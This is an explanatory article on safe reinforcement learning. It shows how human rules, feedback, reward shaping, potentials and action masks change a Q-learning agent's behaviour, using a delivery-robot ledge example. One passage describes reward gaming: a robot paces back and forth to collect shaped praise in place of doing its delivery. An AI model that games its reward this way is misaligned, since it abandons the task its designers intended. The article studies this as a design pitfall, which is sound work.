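# Adding human expert knowledge to Q-learning and other value-based reinforcement learning for safety

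## How Q-learning works and where human knowledge can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of its basic methods. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. It learns these estimates from experience, so without outside help it finds out that an action is harmful by taking it.

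Human experts often know in advance which actions are unsafe. An engineer can write down a rule, a driver can demonstrate a manoeuvre or take the wheel, and a supervisor can veto an action. Researchers have built all of these into Q-learning and methods derived from it to reduce accidents. The effect of such help depends a good deal on which part of the algorithm it affects.

### The Q-value and its update

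At each step, the agent observes a state (a description of its situation), takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards.

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot is at a junction, A, and receives a reward of +10 for reaching its goal. The short route goes through one cell, B, on a ledge. From B, the robot can move forward to the goal or step sideways and fall, which ends the run. The long route crosses solid ground through two cells, C and D, where the robot can only continue along the route. Every step that doesn't reach the goal, including a fall, gives a reward of zero. The engineer who wrote the reward was thinking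 about deliveries and included no penalty for falling.

With γ = 0.9, moving forward from B is worth 10. From A, taking the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking the long route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so a robot that chooses the action with the higher value takes the ledge.

It has to learn them first, and it does so with one rule, applied after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

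Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state where it ended up. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest current estimate among the actions available in s′, or zero if the run has ended. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is the update target, the number the Q-value moves toward. The bracketed term is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate.

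Suppose α = 0.5 and every Q-value starts at zero. On its first run the robot goes short and then forward. The step from A to B gives no reward and leads to a state whose estimates are all zero, so Q(A, short) stays at 0. The step from B gives a reward of 10, so Q(B, forward) becomes 0 + 0.5[10 − 0] = 5. On a second run along the same route, the update at A uses B's new estimate, so Q(A, short) becomes 0 + 0.5[0.9 × 5 − 0] = 2.25, and Q(B, forward) then rises to 7.5. Further runs move the two values toward 9 and 10.

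If the robot steps sideways at B, it falls, and the update is 0 + 0.5[0 + 0 − 0] = 0. The worst outcome for the robot therefore leaves its table unchanged. Until its first successful delivery, the robot has no reason to prefer forward to sideways. Afterwards it does, but Q(A, short) depends on the *best* action at B, so falls never lower the estimated value of heading for the ledge.

### Exploration, and how Sarsa differs

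An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate could settle on the first route that worked. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. At B, where there are two actions, ε = 0.1 means the robot steps sideways on 5% of visits, so it falls on about one crossing in twenty even if its Q-values are perfectly accurate.

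The Q-learning update takes no account of this. It is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one way of acting (always choosing the best action) from data produced by another (choosing the best action most of the time). A close relative, Sarsa, is on-policy. Its update replaces the maximum with the value of the action a′ that the agent really takes next, exploratory or not:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

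Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action. In a standard teaching problem that shows how it differs from Q-learning, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge, receiving a reward of −1 per step and −100 for going over. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, and still falls off occasionally. Sarsa learns a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during training. The section *On-Policy Learning* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* presents on-policy learning as the alternative when ignoring the agent's actual behaviour would be dangerous.

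Sarsa would still choose the short route for the delivery robot, though. With ε = 0.1, it values B at 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and the short route at 8.55, which is still higher than the long route's 8.1. If the engineer adds a penalty of −100 for a fall, B drops to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and the short route to 4.05, so Sarsa takes the long route. Sarsa's caution therefore depends on a reward that penalizes the harm, and it weakens as exploration decreases. With ε at zero, Sarsa too comes to prefer the ledge.

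For human knowledge the off-policy property is a considerable convenience. The Q-learning update needs a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and it makes no difference who chose the action. If a person steers the robot across the ledge, the robot can learn from those steps as if they were its own. Sarsa, given the same steps, would learn the value of the person's way of acting. (The same difference affects what each algorithm learns when people keep interrupting it.)

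### From tables to networks

A table is enough for a robot with four cells but impractical for camera images, which rarely repeat. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network received the last four screen images of a video game and output one Q-value for each available action. Training adjusted its weights to reduce the squared difference between each Q-value and its update target.

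The agent saved its steps in a replay buffer and trained on random batches of 32, so it could learn from the same step many times. Random sampling also made the training examples less correlated, since consecutive frames are very similar. Older versions of the agent had produced much of the data, so the method had to be off-policy, which is why Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning.

Several of the settings Mnih and colleagues used matter for safety, although safety was not their subject. The probability of a random action, ε, started at 1, fell to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there for the rest of the ten million. The buffer kept only the latest million frames and drew from them uniformly, so a rare accident (or an expert's demonstration, had they included one) would be no more likely to be sampled than an uneventful moment, and would eventually be dropped. Training also clipped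 every positive game reward to +1 and every negative one to −1, so a −100 penalty for a fall would have the same effect as a −1 penalty for a scratch. They noted that the agent could not distinguish between rewards of different sizes.

DQN can compare the Q-values of all its actions because there are few of them. A steering angle has infinitely many possible values, so finding the one with the highest Q-value at each step is itself an optimization problem. Actor-critic agents instead train one network, the actor, to choose actions that a second network, the critic, gives high Q-values. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, and *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced SAC, which also favours some randomness in the actor's choices. Both train the actor and critic on data from a replay buffer. They are value-based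 in the broad sense because their behaviour derives from a learned Q-function, so human knowledge that changes the critic will eventually change the actor.

Learned Q-values also tend to be too high. Suppose two actions are each truly worth 5, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is 6 three times in four and 4 otherwise, which averages 5.5. The maximum in the update target favors overestimates in the same way, and each update passes them back to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that actor-critic agents have the same bias, and warned that accumulated error can give arbitrarily bad states high estimated values. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values in the target. This may make some estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues considered that much less harmful, because the actor avoids actions with low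 estimates and so does not spread the error.

### Why trial and error is a safety problem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table version converges to the correct values if rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink suitably, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They added that, in the setting the theorem covers, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions. The guarantee therefore requires the agent to keep trying dangerous actions, such as the robot stepping off the ledge.

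In practice, a standard agent such as DQN makes around a million catastrophic mistakes in training, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues. In a game, these mistakes waste only computing time. On a real machine, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out, a badly chosen action may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. The usual way to avoid this is to train in simulation. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected simulation to become less adequate, because some of what matters, especially human behaviour, is hard to simulate.

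The argument for adding human knowledge is that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can learn that the state is bad. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) concluded that in high-risk settings an agent cannot avoid harm completely without some knowledge from outside its own experience.

"Safe" has two meanings in this literature, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Safety during training concerns the harm an agent does while it learns, and safety of the finished agent concerns what it does once learning and exploration have stopped. With ε = 0.1 and accurate Q-values, the delivery robot takes the short route on 95% of runs and falls on 5% of those, or about 48 falls per thousand runs. Once exploration is switched off, it never falls on a dry floor. But if the floor at B is slippery and the robot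 slides off with probability p even when it moves forward, the short route is worth 9(1 − p), which is more than the longer route's 8.1 for any p below 0.1. A perfectly trained robot would then take the short route to save one step, even if it fell on almost one crossing in ten.

The reward doesn't properly capture either kind of harm, so researchers track a separate safety cost, which is a count or sum of harmful events such as crashes. For the robot, it is 1 for each fall and 0 otherwise. The total over training measures safety in the first sense, and the total per run of the finished agent measures it in the second. Ray and colleagues proposed that the field standardise on constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a cost of this kind under a limit. A total can still mislead, because ten unsafe steps in a row may be much worse than ten isolated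 ones.

### Five places where a human can act

Human knowledge can enter the learning loop at five points. At the ledge they look like this:

1. The actions allowed. A rule removes "sideways" from the options at B, so that neither the Q-values nor random exploration can select it.
2. The action carried out. The robot proposes a sideways step, and a person or an automatic check blocks it, or a person seizes the controls and drives forward.
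3. The reward. An engineer writes in a penalty for falls, or an observer presses a button for good or bad behaviour.
4. The stored data. An expert's recorded crossing goes into the replay buffer, and the agent trains on it alongside its own steps.
5. The update target. The designer changes the number toward which Q-values move, for instance to favour an expert's action or to give more weight to what could go wrong.

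*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar scheme, in which a program between the agent and the environment lets a human alter actions, rewards or observed states. Altering states covers simplified observations and training in simulation. Because the scheme treats the agent as a black box, it works with any learning algorithm but cannot change the replay buffer or the update target. A single intervention can change both the action carried out and the reward. In the paper's example, a grid with lava pits, the human stops the agent from stepping into the lava, leaves it where it was and sends it a reward of −200 or lower.

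García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change the optimisation criterion (what the agent tries to maximise) and methods that use outside knowledge or a measure of risk to change the exploration process. Changing the update target belongs to the first group. One of their examples, from Gaskett, replaces the maximum in the target with (1 − β) max Q(s′,a′) + β min Q(s′,a′), where β sets the degree of pessimism. At B the best action is worth 10 and the worst 0, so the short route is worth 9(1 − β). Any β above 0.1 makes the robot take the long route, even though the reward includes no penalty for falls. But in Gaskett's tests on a cliff world with random outcomes, β = 0.5 was about as pessimistic as a pure worst-case rule, and the agent reached the goal only in some cases.

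Most of the other entry points fall under exploration. Demonstrations can supply starting Q-values or a ready-made policy, while lists of permitted actions and actions supplied by a teacher both count as teacher advice. García and Fernández also classify rewards given by a human teacher as advice, although an agent that learns from them is plainly maximising something different. They put a risk penalty subtracted from the return under the criterion, but concede that the two categories overlap, since a new criterion also changes how the agent explores.

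The division matches the two senses of safety fairly well. Most of the criterion methods in the survey aim for a safe final policy but let the agent run into trouble while it learns. Teacher advice can protect the agent from the first step onward, but it requires someone to give the advice and, in some versions, to watch constantly. Demonstrations used only to set the starting values fall in between. They reduce early mistakes, but later exploration can still take the agent into states that no demonstration covered.

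## Advice, evaluative feedback and changes to the reward

The mildest way to add human knowledge is to guide the agent but leave it in control. A person can give it a rule, press a button when it behaves well or badly, or change its reward. The agent also keeps learning from its own experience, which may conflict with the person's guidance. At the ledge, an engineer who worries about falls wants the robot to take the long route, but the accurate Q-values are 9 for the short route and 8.1 for the long one. Whether the robot still takes the long route after a thousand runs depends on how the engineer's knowledge was added. In most of the methods below, experience eventually overrides the human guidance, because the researchers who designed them wanted faster learning and assumed the reward was correct.

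### Rules written into the network

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, built a Q-learner that accepts advice at any point in training. An observer watches the agent and occasionally writes advice in a simple programming language. Course slides from Kansas State University (2000) reproduce some of the advice for an agent learning a video game. One rule tells the agent to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. Another tells it to push and move east repeatedly when it is surrounded.

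A compiler turns each rule into extra units and connections in the network that computes the Q-values. For example, the unit for the first rule could have a bias of −6 and a weight of 4 on the connection from each of the two conditions. Its input is then +2 when both conditions hold and −2 when only one does, so it switches on only when the rule applies. A connection from this unit then raises the Q-value of moving east.

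After that, training adjusts the rule's weights like any others. Suppose the engineer advises the delivery robot to move forward at B, and this adds 2 to Q(B, forward) in a network that otherwise outputs zero. Except when it explores, the robot goes forward from its first visit, which spares it the early falls, and experience then confirms the advice. Suppose the engineer also advises the long route at A. The robot follows this advice at first, but each time exploration takes it across the ledge, Q(A, short) moves closer to 9. Q(A, long) settles at 8.1, so the robot eventually abandons the long route.

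Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward at any stage of training, and that further advice brought further gains. Torrey, Walker and colleagues later used an advice-taker, based on a different kind of model, that can also refine or drop the advice. This is a sensible precaution when the advice may be wrong, but when the reward is wrong, it leads the learner to discard advice that would have corrected for the error.

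Rules also have to be in a form the program can read. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) worked on translating English advice into formal rules for a simulated soccer player. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, pointed out that the language component of that system needed hand-labelled examples. They also raised the more basic difficulty that a trainer can often see that an agent has done well or badly without being able to say why.

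### Learning to predict praise and criticism

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the trainer uses only two buttons, one for approval and one for disapproval. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s,a) that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. When the trainer presses a button, the agent compares the feedback with its prediction and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent leaves Ĥ unchanged, since the trainer may have stopped watching.

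TAMER does not add up future feedback as Q-learning adds up future reward. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who disapproves of an action has already considered where it leads, so the feedback is an assessment of the action that already includes its consequences. Ĥ therefore resembles a Q-value more than a reward. Agents that learn from preference-based reward models, by contrast, do add up the predicted rewards. If the trainer presses the disapproval button as the robot turns toward the ledge, Ĥ(A, short) drops below Ĥ(A, long), and on the next run the robot goes the long way. The robot can learn this without falling and without anyone writing a penalty.

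The press comes after the action, though, so nothing in the method stops the robot when it first turns toward the ledge, and it may step sideways before the trainer reacts. In fast tasks, it also isn't obvious which action the trainer meant. Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press over recent steps, assuming that people need at least 0.2 seconds to respond. In one of their tasks, a step lasted about 0.15 seconds, and they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press falls exactly at the end of a step, that step gets no credit. The step before it gets 25%, because a quarter of the range of possible delays falls within it, and the two steps before that get 37.5% each.

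Knox and Stone tested TAMER with people who knew nothing about the learning algorithm, at least a quarter of whom could not program. Nine of these people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The most Knox and Stone could get from Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads each update over several earlier steps, was about 30 lines per game, after hundreds of games. Other methods eventually did much better. One reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, but it had learned nothing in the first 500.

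Another nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The TAMER agents beat a well-tuned Sarsa(λ) agent for the first five episodes and then performed about equally. The five worst trainers produced agents somewhat worse than Sarsa(λ). TAMER's advantage therefore comes early in learning, when an agent exploring at random also does the most damage. Knox and Stone cited damaging mistakes, such as a car learning by hitting barriers, as a reason for the work, but they measured lines cleared and time to reach the goal.

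### Four ways to combine feedback with Q-values

A TAMER agent ignores the task reward even when one exists. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, set out to use both human feedback and the task reward. They described human feedback as rich in information but flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards, and the task reward as poor in information but flawless, because it defines the best behaviour. They tried eight ways of feeding a trained Ĥ, TAMER's model of human feedback, into Sarsa(λ). In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) examined the four most successful in detail. Each has a parameter β that sets how strongly the human feedback influences the agent.

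The table applies the four methods to a Q-learning robot at A. In this example, the trainer's feedback has given Ĥ(A, short) = −1 and Ĥ(A, long) = +1, Ĥ is zero everywhere else, and β stays at 1.

| Technique | What changes | Short against long at A | Route in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward becomes R + βĤ | 8 against 9.1 | Long |
| Q augmentation | Q + βĤ replaces Q everywhere, including in updates | Starts at −1 against 1, ends at 9 against 8.1 | Short |
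| Action biasing | Q + βĤ replaces Q only when the agent chooses an action | 8 against 9.1 | Long, although the stored Q-values remain 9 and 8.1 |
| Control sharing | With probability β, the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ | No change to the values | Long |

With Q augmentation, the agent ends up back on the ledge because the sum Q + βĤ appears on both sides of the update. Learning moves the whole sum toward the true value, so the human contribution only changes where learning starts, and its effect disappears with experience.

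Reward shaping keeps the human influence but can distort the task, because praise now counts as reward and the agent will collect as much of it as it can. If the robot could pace back and forth and receive a predicted +1 for every step, then with γ = 0.9 pacing forever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, more than the 9 it can get from A by making the delivery.

In the 2012 experiments, on Mountain Car and a task in which a cart balances a pole, action biasing and control sharing did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. On the pole task, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best setting. Knox and Stone concluded that a technique works better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it interferes with the update. They noted that this went against the usual practice of simply adding human feedback to the reward.

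They rank the techniques by task reward, however, and state that only the task reward defines optimal behaviour, with Ĥ serving as guidance. They therefore made β fade in every technique except Q augmentation, multiplying it by a fixed factor after each episode (0.98 in the 2010 experiments). With action biasing, the robot stays off the ledge as long as 8.1 + β is greater than 9 − β, which means β must be above 0.45. If β starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% per run, it falls below 0.45 after 40 runs, and the robot goes back to the short route. An engineer who wants the trainer's caution to last has to keep β fixed, but then the effect of the trainer's mistakes lasts too.

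In the 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone found that nearly all of their combinations worked better when the Q-values started low than when they started high. This also matters for safety, because high starting values, a common way to encourage exploration, can push the agent toward the actions that the trainer disapproved of. Q-values that start above any return the agent can obtain fall only for actions that the agent tries. If the trainer's influence leads the robot along the long route, Q(A, long) drops toward 8.1 while Q(A, short) stays at its inflated starting value, so the robot eventually tries the ledge.

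The methods above assume that the human has finished training the agent before reinforcement learning begins. In the 2012 paper, a trainer can also give feedback at any time during learning. The program records where in the task the trainer has recently given feedback, raises β there, and lets it decay when the feedback stops. Both action biasing and control sharing beat Sarsa(λ) on both tasks, but with three runs per condition the differences could not reach statistical significance. The trainer was one of the authors, and each session took about 8 minutes on Mountain Car and 15 on the pole task. This version is more useful for a supervisor who notices a new danger halfway through training, but the influence of the feedback still fades.

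### Feedback as evidence about the best action

Choosing β by hand is awkward, because nothing in the feedback indicates how large it should be. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, replaced it with a probability. Their method, called Advise, treats each press of a button as a label that marks an action as right or wrong, and it assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state, then the probability that the action is the right one is

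C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This is Bayes' rule with even prior odds and independent labels. With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, it gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. A single "right" label gives 0.8, and two "wrong" labels (Δ = −2) give 0.06. If C = 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and the result is 0.5 regardless of the number of labels.

The agent also gets a probability from its own experience, using Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each Q-value instead of one number. The agent then multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the robot's experience gives the short route a 90% chance of being best, and the trainer has marked it wrong three times and said nothing about the long route. The products are 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.014 for the short route and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route about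 78% of the time. If many more runs raise the short route's chance from experience to 99.9%, the robot takes the long route only about 3% of the time with the same three labels.

This is a reasonable way to weigh evidence if the trainer's feedback and the Q-values measure the same thing. On the ledge they differ, because the trainer marks the short route wrong when robots fall there, while the Q-values estimate a reward that does not include falls. More deliveries make the robot more confident in its Q-values but give it no evidence about the trainer's judgment.

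The independence assumption also leads to overconfidence when a trainer misunderstands the task and repeats the same mistake. With C = 0.8, giving the same wrong label five times produces 99.9% confidence in it.

Griffith and colleagues presented Advise as an alternative to methods that convert feedback into rewards or values, and tested it against Bayesian Q-learning on the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, doubted this distinction, arguing that Δ, a count of labels for a state and an action, is essentially a value already. That seems right in that Δ is a number stored for each state and action. But Δ never enters an update target, so praise cannot accumulate along a path as it does when a designer adds it to the reward.

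### Advising on a fixed budget

The methods so far don't limit how much attention the trainer must give, but a person can't watch a robot for ten thousand runs. In action advising, a teacher, either a person or an agent that already knows the task, can suggest actions to a learning agent only a fixed number of times. How much those suggestions help can depend heavily on when the teacher makes them.

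The simplest plan is to advise at every step until the budget runs out. With a budget of 20 the delivery robot would use it up in seven to ten runs, and much of it would go on cells C and D, where there is only one thing to do. A better plan is to speak up only where the choice matters, which a teacher with its own Q-values can measure as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

This importance is 10 at B, 0.9 at A and zero at C and D. A teacher that advises only above a threshold such as 5 gives all its advice at B. If it can see what the robot is about to do, it can also limit its advice to moments when the robot is about to make a mistake. If the robot steps sideways once in twenty crossings, 20 suggestions would then last for about 400 crossings. After that, the robot falls as often as it did without advice, unless exploration has decreased by then.

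The importance measure is based on the reward, so it misses any harm that the reward leaves out. If the floor at B is slippery and the robot slides off on one crossing in ten, the short and long routes are each worth 8.1. The importance at A is then zero, even though one route carries a 10% chance of a fall and the other carries none. To use the advice budget to prevent harm, the teacher would need to compare expected safety costs as well as expected rewards.

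### Potentials and penalties

Changing the reward needs no trainer at all once training has begun, which makes it the cheapest option here. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the extra reward instead of doing the task, like the robot that paces back and forth for praise. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to rule this out. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with Φ = 0 at the end of a run. At each step the agent receives, on top of its normal reward, the bonus

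F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. The proof takes a few lines. Consider a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. What remains is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first part is zero because the potential is zero at the end. (If the run never ends, that part shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.) So every run that starts in s collects the same total bonus, −Φ(s), whatever the agent does along the way. The new Q-values are therefore

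Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

All actions in a state shift by the same amount, and their order stays as it was.

Knox and Stone report that the theorem's converse also holds under a few assumptions, so a fixed bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged only if it has this form. One of their eight combinations turned Ĥ into a potential by taking the highest predicted feedback in each state. It had the least effect of the eight, which suggested to them that trainers' feedback contains information about which action is better in a state but very little about which states are better.

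Invariance suits a designer who trusts the reward and wants to speed up learning, but it means that an engineer cannot use potentials to keep a robot off a ledge. Suppose the engineer sets Φ(B) = −5 and leaves every other potential at zero. Moving from A to B now adds 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 to the reward, and leaving B adds 5. Moving forward from B is then worth 10 + 5 = 15, so the short route is worth −4.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 9, the same as before.

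The potential does delay the robot's switch to the ledge. With α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero, the first trip to B lowers Q(A, short) to −2.25. The robot then switches to the long route and returns to B only when it explores, on about one run in twenty. Each successful crossing raises the estimate. On the seventh crossing, Q(A, short) reaches 8.19, which is more than the long route's 8.1, and from then on the robot takes the ledge whenever it isn't exploring. At one exploratory trip in twenty runs, this takes about 120 runs.

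Even this delay can backfire. The robot gets the +5 for leaving B even if it falls off. If it steps sideways on its first visit, Q(B, sideways) becomes 2.5 while Q(B, forward) is still zero. It will then keep stepping sideways at B, about 19 more times on average, until a random choice sends it forward. Without the potential, the two actions would have stayed tied at zero, and a random tie-break could have sent the robot forward on its next visit.

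A plain penalty behaves differently because no later bonus cancels it. If the engineer subtracts 2 from the reward whenever the robot enters B, the short route is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The long route is still worth 8.1, so it is now the better choice, and more experience does not change that.

The engineer must choose the size of the penalty for using the ledge. Any penalty below 0.9 is too small to change the robot's route. A penalty of 2 is enough if the detour takes three steps, or four, when it is worth 7.29, but a five-step detour is worth only 6.56 and the robot goes back to the ledge. A penalty of 100 keeps the robot off the ledge under all circumstances, so if a delivery is possible only across the ledge and the robot can stand still without a penalty, it will stand still.

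The effect of a penalty also depends on what it is for. On a dry floor, a penalty of 100 for falling does not change a Q-learning robot's route, because falls never lower Q(A, short). The penalty can change the route when the robot sometimes falls despite its choices. If the robot slips with probability p, moving forward from B is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, and the long route is better once p exceeds about 0.9%. Without the penalty, the long route is better only when p exceeds 10%. This calculation relies on accurate Q-values, and in agents with neural networks even large penalties have failed to eliminate catastrophes, as the section on blocking explains.

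So the engineer has to decide whether the original reward is right. If it is, a potential can guide the robot without changing which policy is best. If the reward leaves out a harm, the engineer needs to change it in a way that alters the best policy. The theorem's guarantee then no longer applies, and a badly chosen number could make the wrong policy best.

### What designers find natural to write

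People find it hard to choose good numbers, and experiments seldom test whether they can. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) observes that researchers use simulated feedback to test many of the algorithms that learn from human instructions, and that they look mainly at how quickly the agent learns. This leaves out the person's experience, such as how frustrating the agent is to teach.

In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues asked 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers to improve a table-based Q-learning agent, and compared three ways of doing it. In the first, the designer simplifies the states so that the agent treats many of them as one. In the second, the designer adds a shaping reward. In the third, which the researchers proposed, the designer writes a function σ that rates the similarity of two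 state–action pairs from 0 to 1. After each step, the agent updates the pair it experienced and also every similar pair, in proportion to σ.

Similarities could be used to make learning safer, though Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test this. Suppose that a fall carries a penalty of 100 and that the engineer has declared a second ledge in the robot's area 50% similar to the first. With α = 0.5, one fall from the first ledge lowers the value of stepping sideways there from 0 to −50. The same update lowers the value of stepping sideways at the second ledge to −25, before the robot has been there.

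The students had 45 minutes for each agent. In a simple soccer game, for which everyone received a ready-made potential-based reward, 12 of 16 students wrote similarities that beat plain Q-learning during training. Only 3 of 16 managed it by simplifying the states. Another 16 students worked on a pursuit task, in which two predators chase a prey around a grid, and this time they wrote their own shaping rewards. The average number of turns the predators needed during training was as follows:

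| Agent | Turns to catch the prey | Students who beat plain Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 144 | – |
| Simplified states | 132 | 4 of 16 |
| Similarities | 110 | 14 of 16 |
| Shaping reward | 45 | 15 of 16 |
| Shaping reward and similarities | 37 | 14 of 16 |

Nearly all the successful shaping rewards gave a bonus for moving toward the prey and a penalty for moving in any other direction. Students also found similarities the hardest of the three to write for this task.

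The last 16 students worked on a version of the video game Super Mario. Of the 48 agents they wrote, 34 (71%) failed, meaning that they did no better than plain Q-learning on either of the study's two measures, average performance during training and performance at the end. The failures included 11 of the 16 agents with shaping rewards and 13 of the 16 with similarities. For this game, the students still rated similarities as the most suitable method, at 8.3 out of 10 against 4.7 for shaping rewards. Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly blamed the time limit, since the game is far more complex and each test took up to half a minute. They also pointed out that the simple idea from the pursuit task has no equivalent in Mario, where rewarding movement toward the princess is not enough because the character must also avoid enemies and gaps.

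That difference is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write safety into a reward. Designers did well when the task came down to progress in a single direction, but badly when they had to weigh progress against several hazards. Skill and time helped only up to a point. The expert who worked on Mario spent about two hours on a shaping reward, and the resulting agent learned faster than his other agents. But he reported that his first or second attempt had been the best and that the functions got worse as he kept working on them.

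## Rules that forbid actions: masks and shields

A rule that forbids an action, unlike advice or a penalty, removes the action from the agent's options whatever the Q-values are. An engineer who forbids the delivery robot to step sideways at B does not have to work out how large a penalty is needed or wait for the robot to learn to avoid the step. But the rule has to be right and cover the danger. Forbidding an action also has a side effect on the Q-values, because the agent gathers no experience of actions it cannot take.

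### From a rule to a mask

A mask is a list of the actions allowed in a state. The engineer makes one by writing a test that takes a state and an action and returns "allowed" or "forbidden". Let S(s) be the set of actions that pass in state s. The agent takes the action in S(s) with the highest Q-value, and when it explores, it picks at random from S(s). At B, only "forward" passes, so the robot never steps off the ledge, even when it explores on its first run.

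The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes masking from replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for another after the agent has chosen, and from projection, which moves it to the nearest safe one. The survey adds that masking needs an efficient way to find a large enough set of safe actions in every state. At the ledge this takes one line of code, but for a car on a motorway it takes a prediction of where the other cars will be. (Programs can also infer constraints from demonstrations, which the next section covers.)

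A mask covers only the dangers its author thought of. If the floor at B is slippery and the robot slides off while moving forward, a rule against sideways steps does not help.

### Masking the update target

The mask must apply to the maximum in the update target as well as to the agent's choices, because otherwise the maximum still includes forbidden actions. Suppose the mask applies only to the choices, and every Q-value starts at 12 to encourage exploration. As the robot crosses the ledge, Q(B, forward) falls to its true value of 10. Q(B, sideways) stays at 12, because the mask stops the robot from trying that action. The robot therefore values the short route at 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of 9.

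On a dry floor the error is harmless because the short route is better anyway. But suppose the floor is slippery and the robot slides off on one crossing in five. Moving forward from B is then worth 8 and the short route 7.2, so the robot should take the long route, which is worth 8.1. With the inflated target, it still values the short route at 10.8 and keeps using the ledge, so applying a correct safety rule in only one of the two places causes falls. More experience doesn't correct the estimate, because the mask prevents the few sideways steps that would lower the estimate of 12 and make the robot switch to the long route.

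Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, put the mask inside the maximum as well:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)], with the maximum taken only over a′ in S(s′)

They showed that applying the rules only when the agent picks its actions can give a poor result even if every Q-value is accurate. In their example, one branch of a fork leads to a safe ending worth 2. The other leads to a second fork, with an unsafe ending worth 3 and a safe one worth 1. Ordinary Q-learning values the second branch at 3, so the agent takes it. The mask then blocks the unsafe ending, and the agent gets only 1. If the mask is also applied in the Q-learning target, the second branch is valued at 1, so the agent takes the first branch and gets 2. In larger versions of this problem, the masked update needed 25% to 90% fewer samples than Q-learning with an infinite penalty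 for unsafe states, and the reduction grew with the number of misleading branches.

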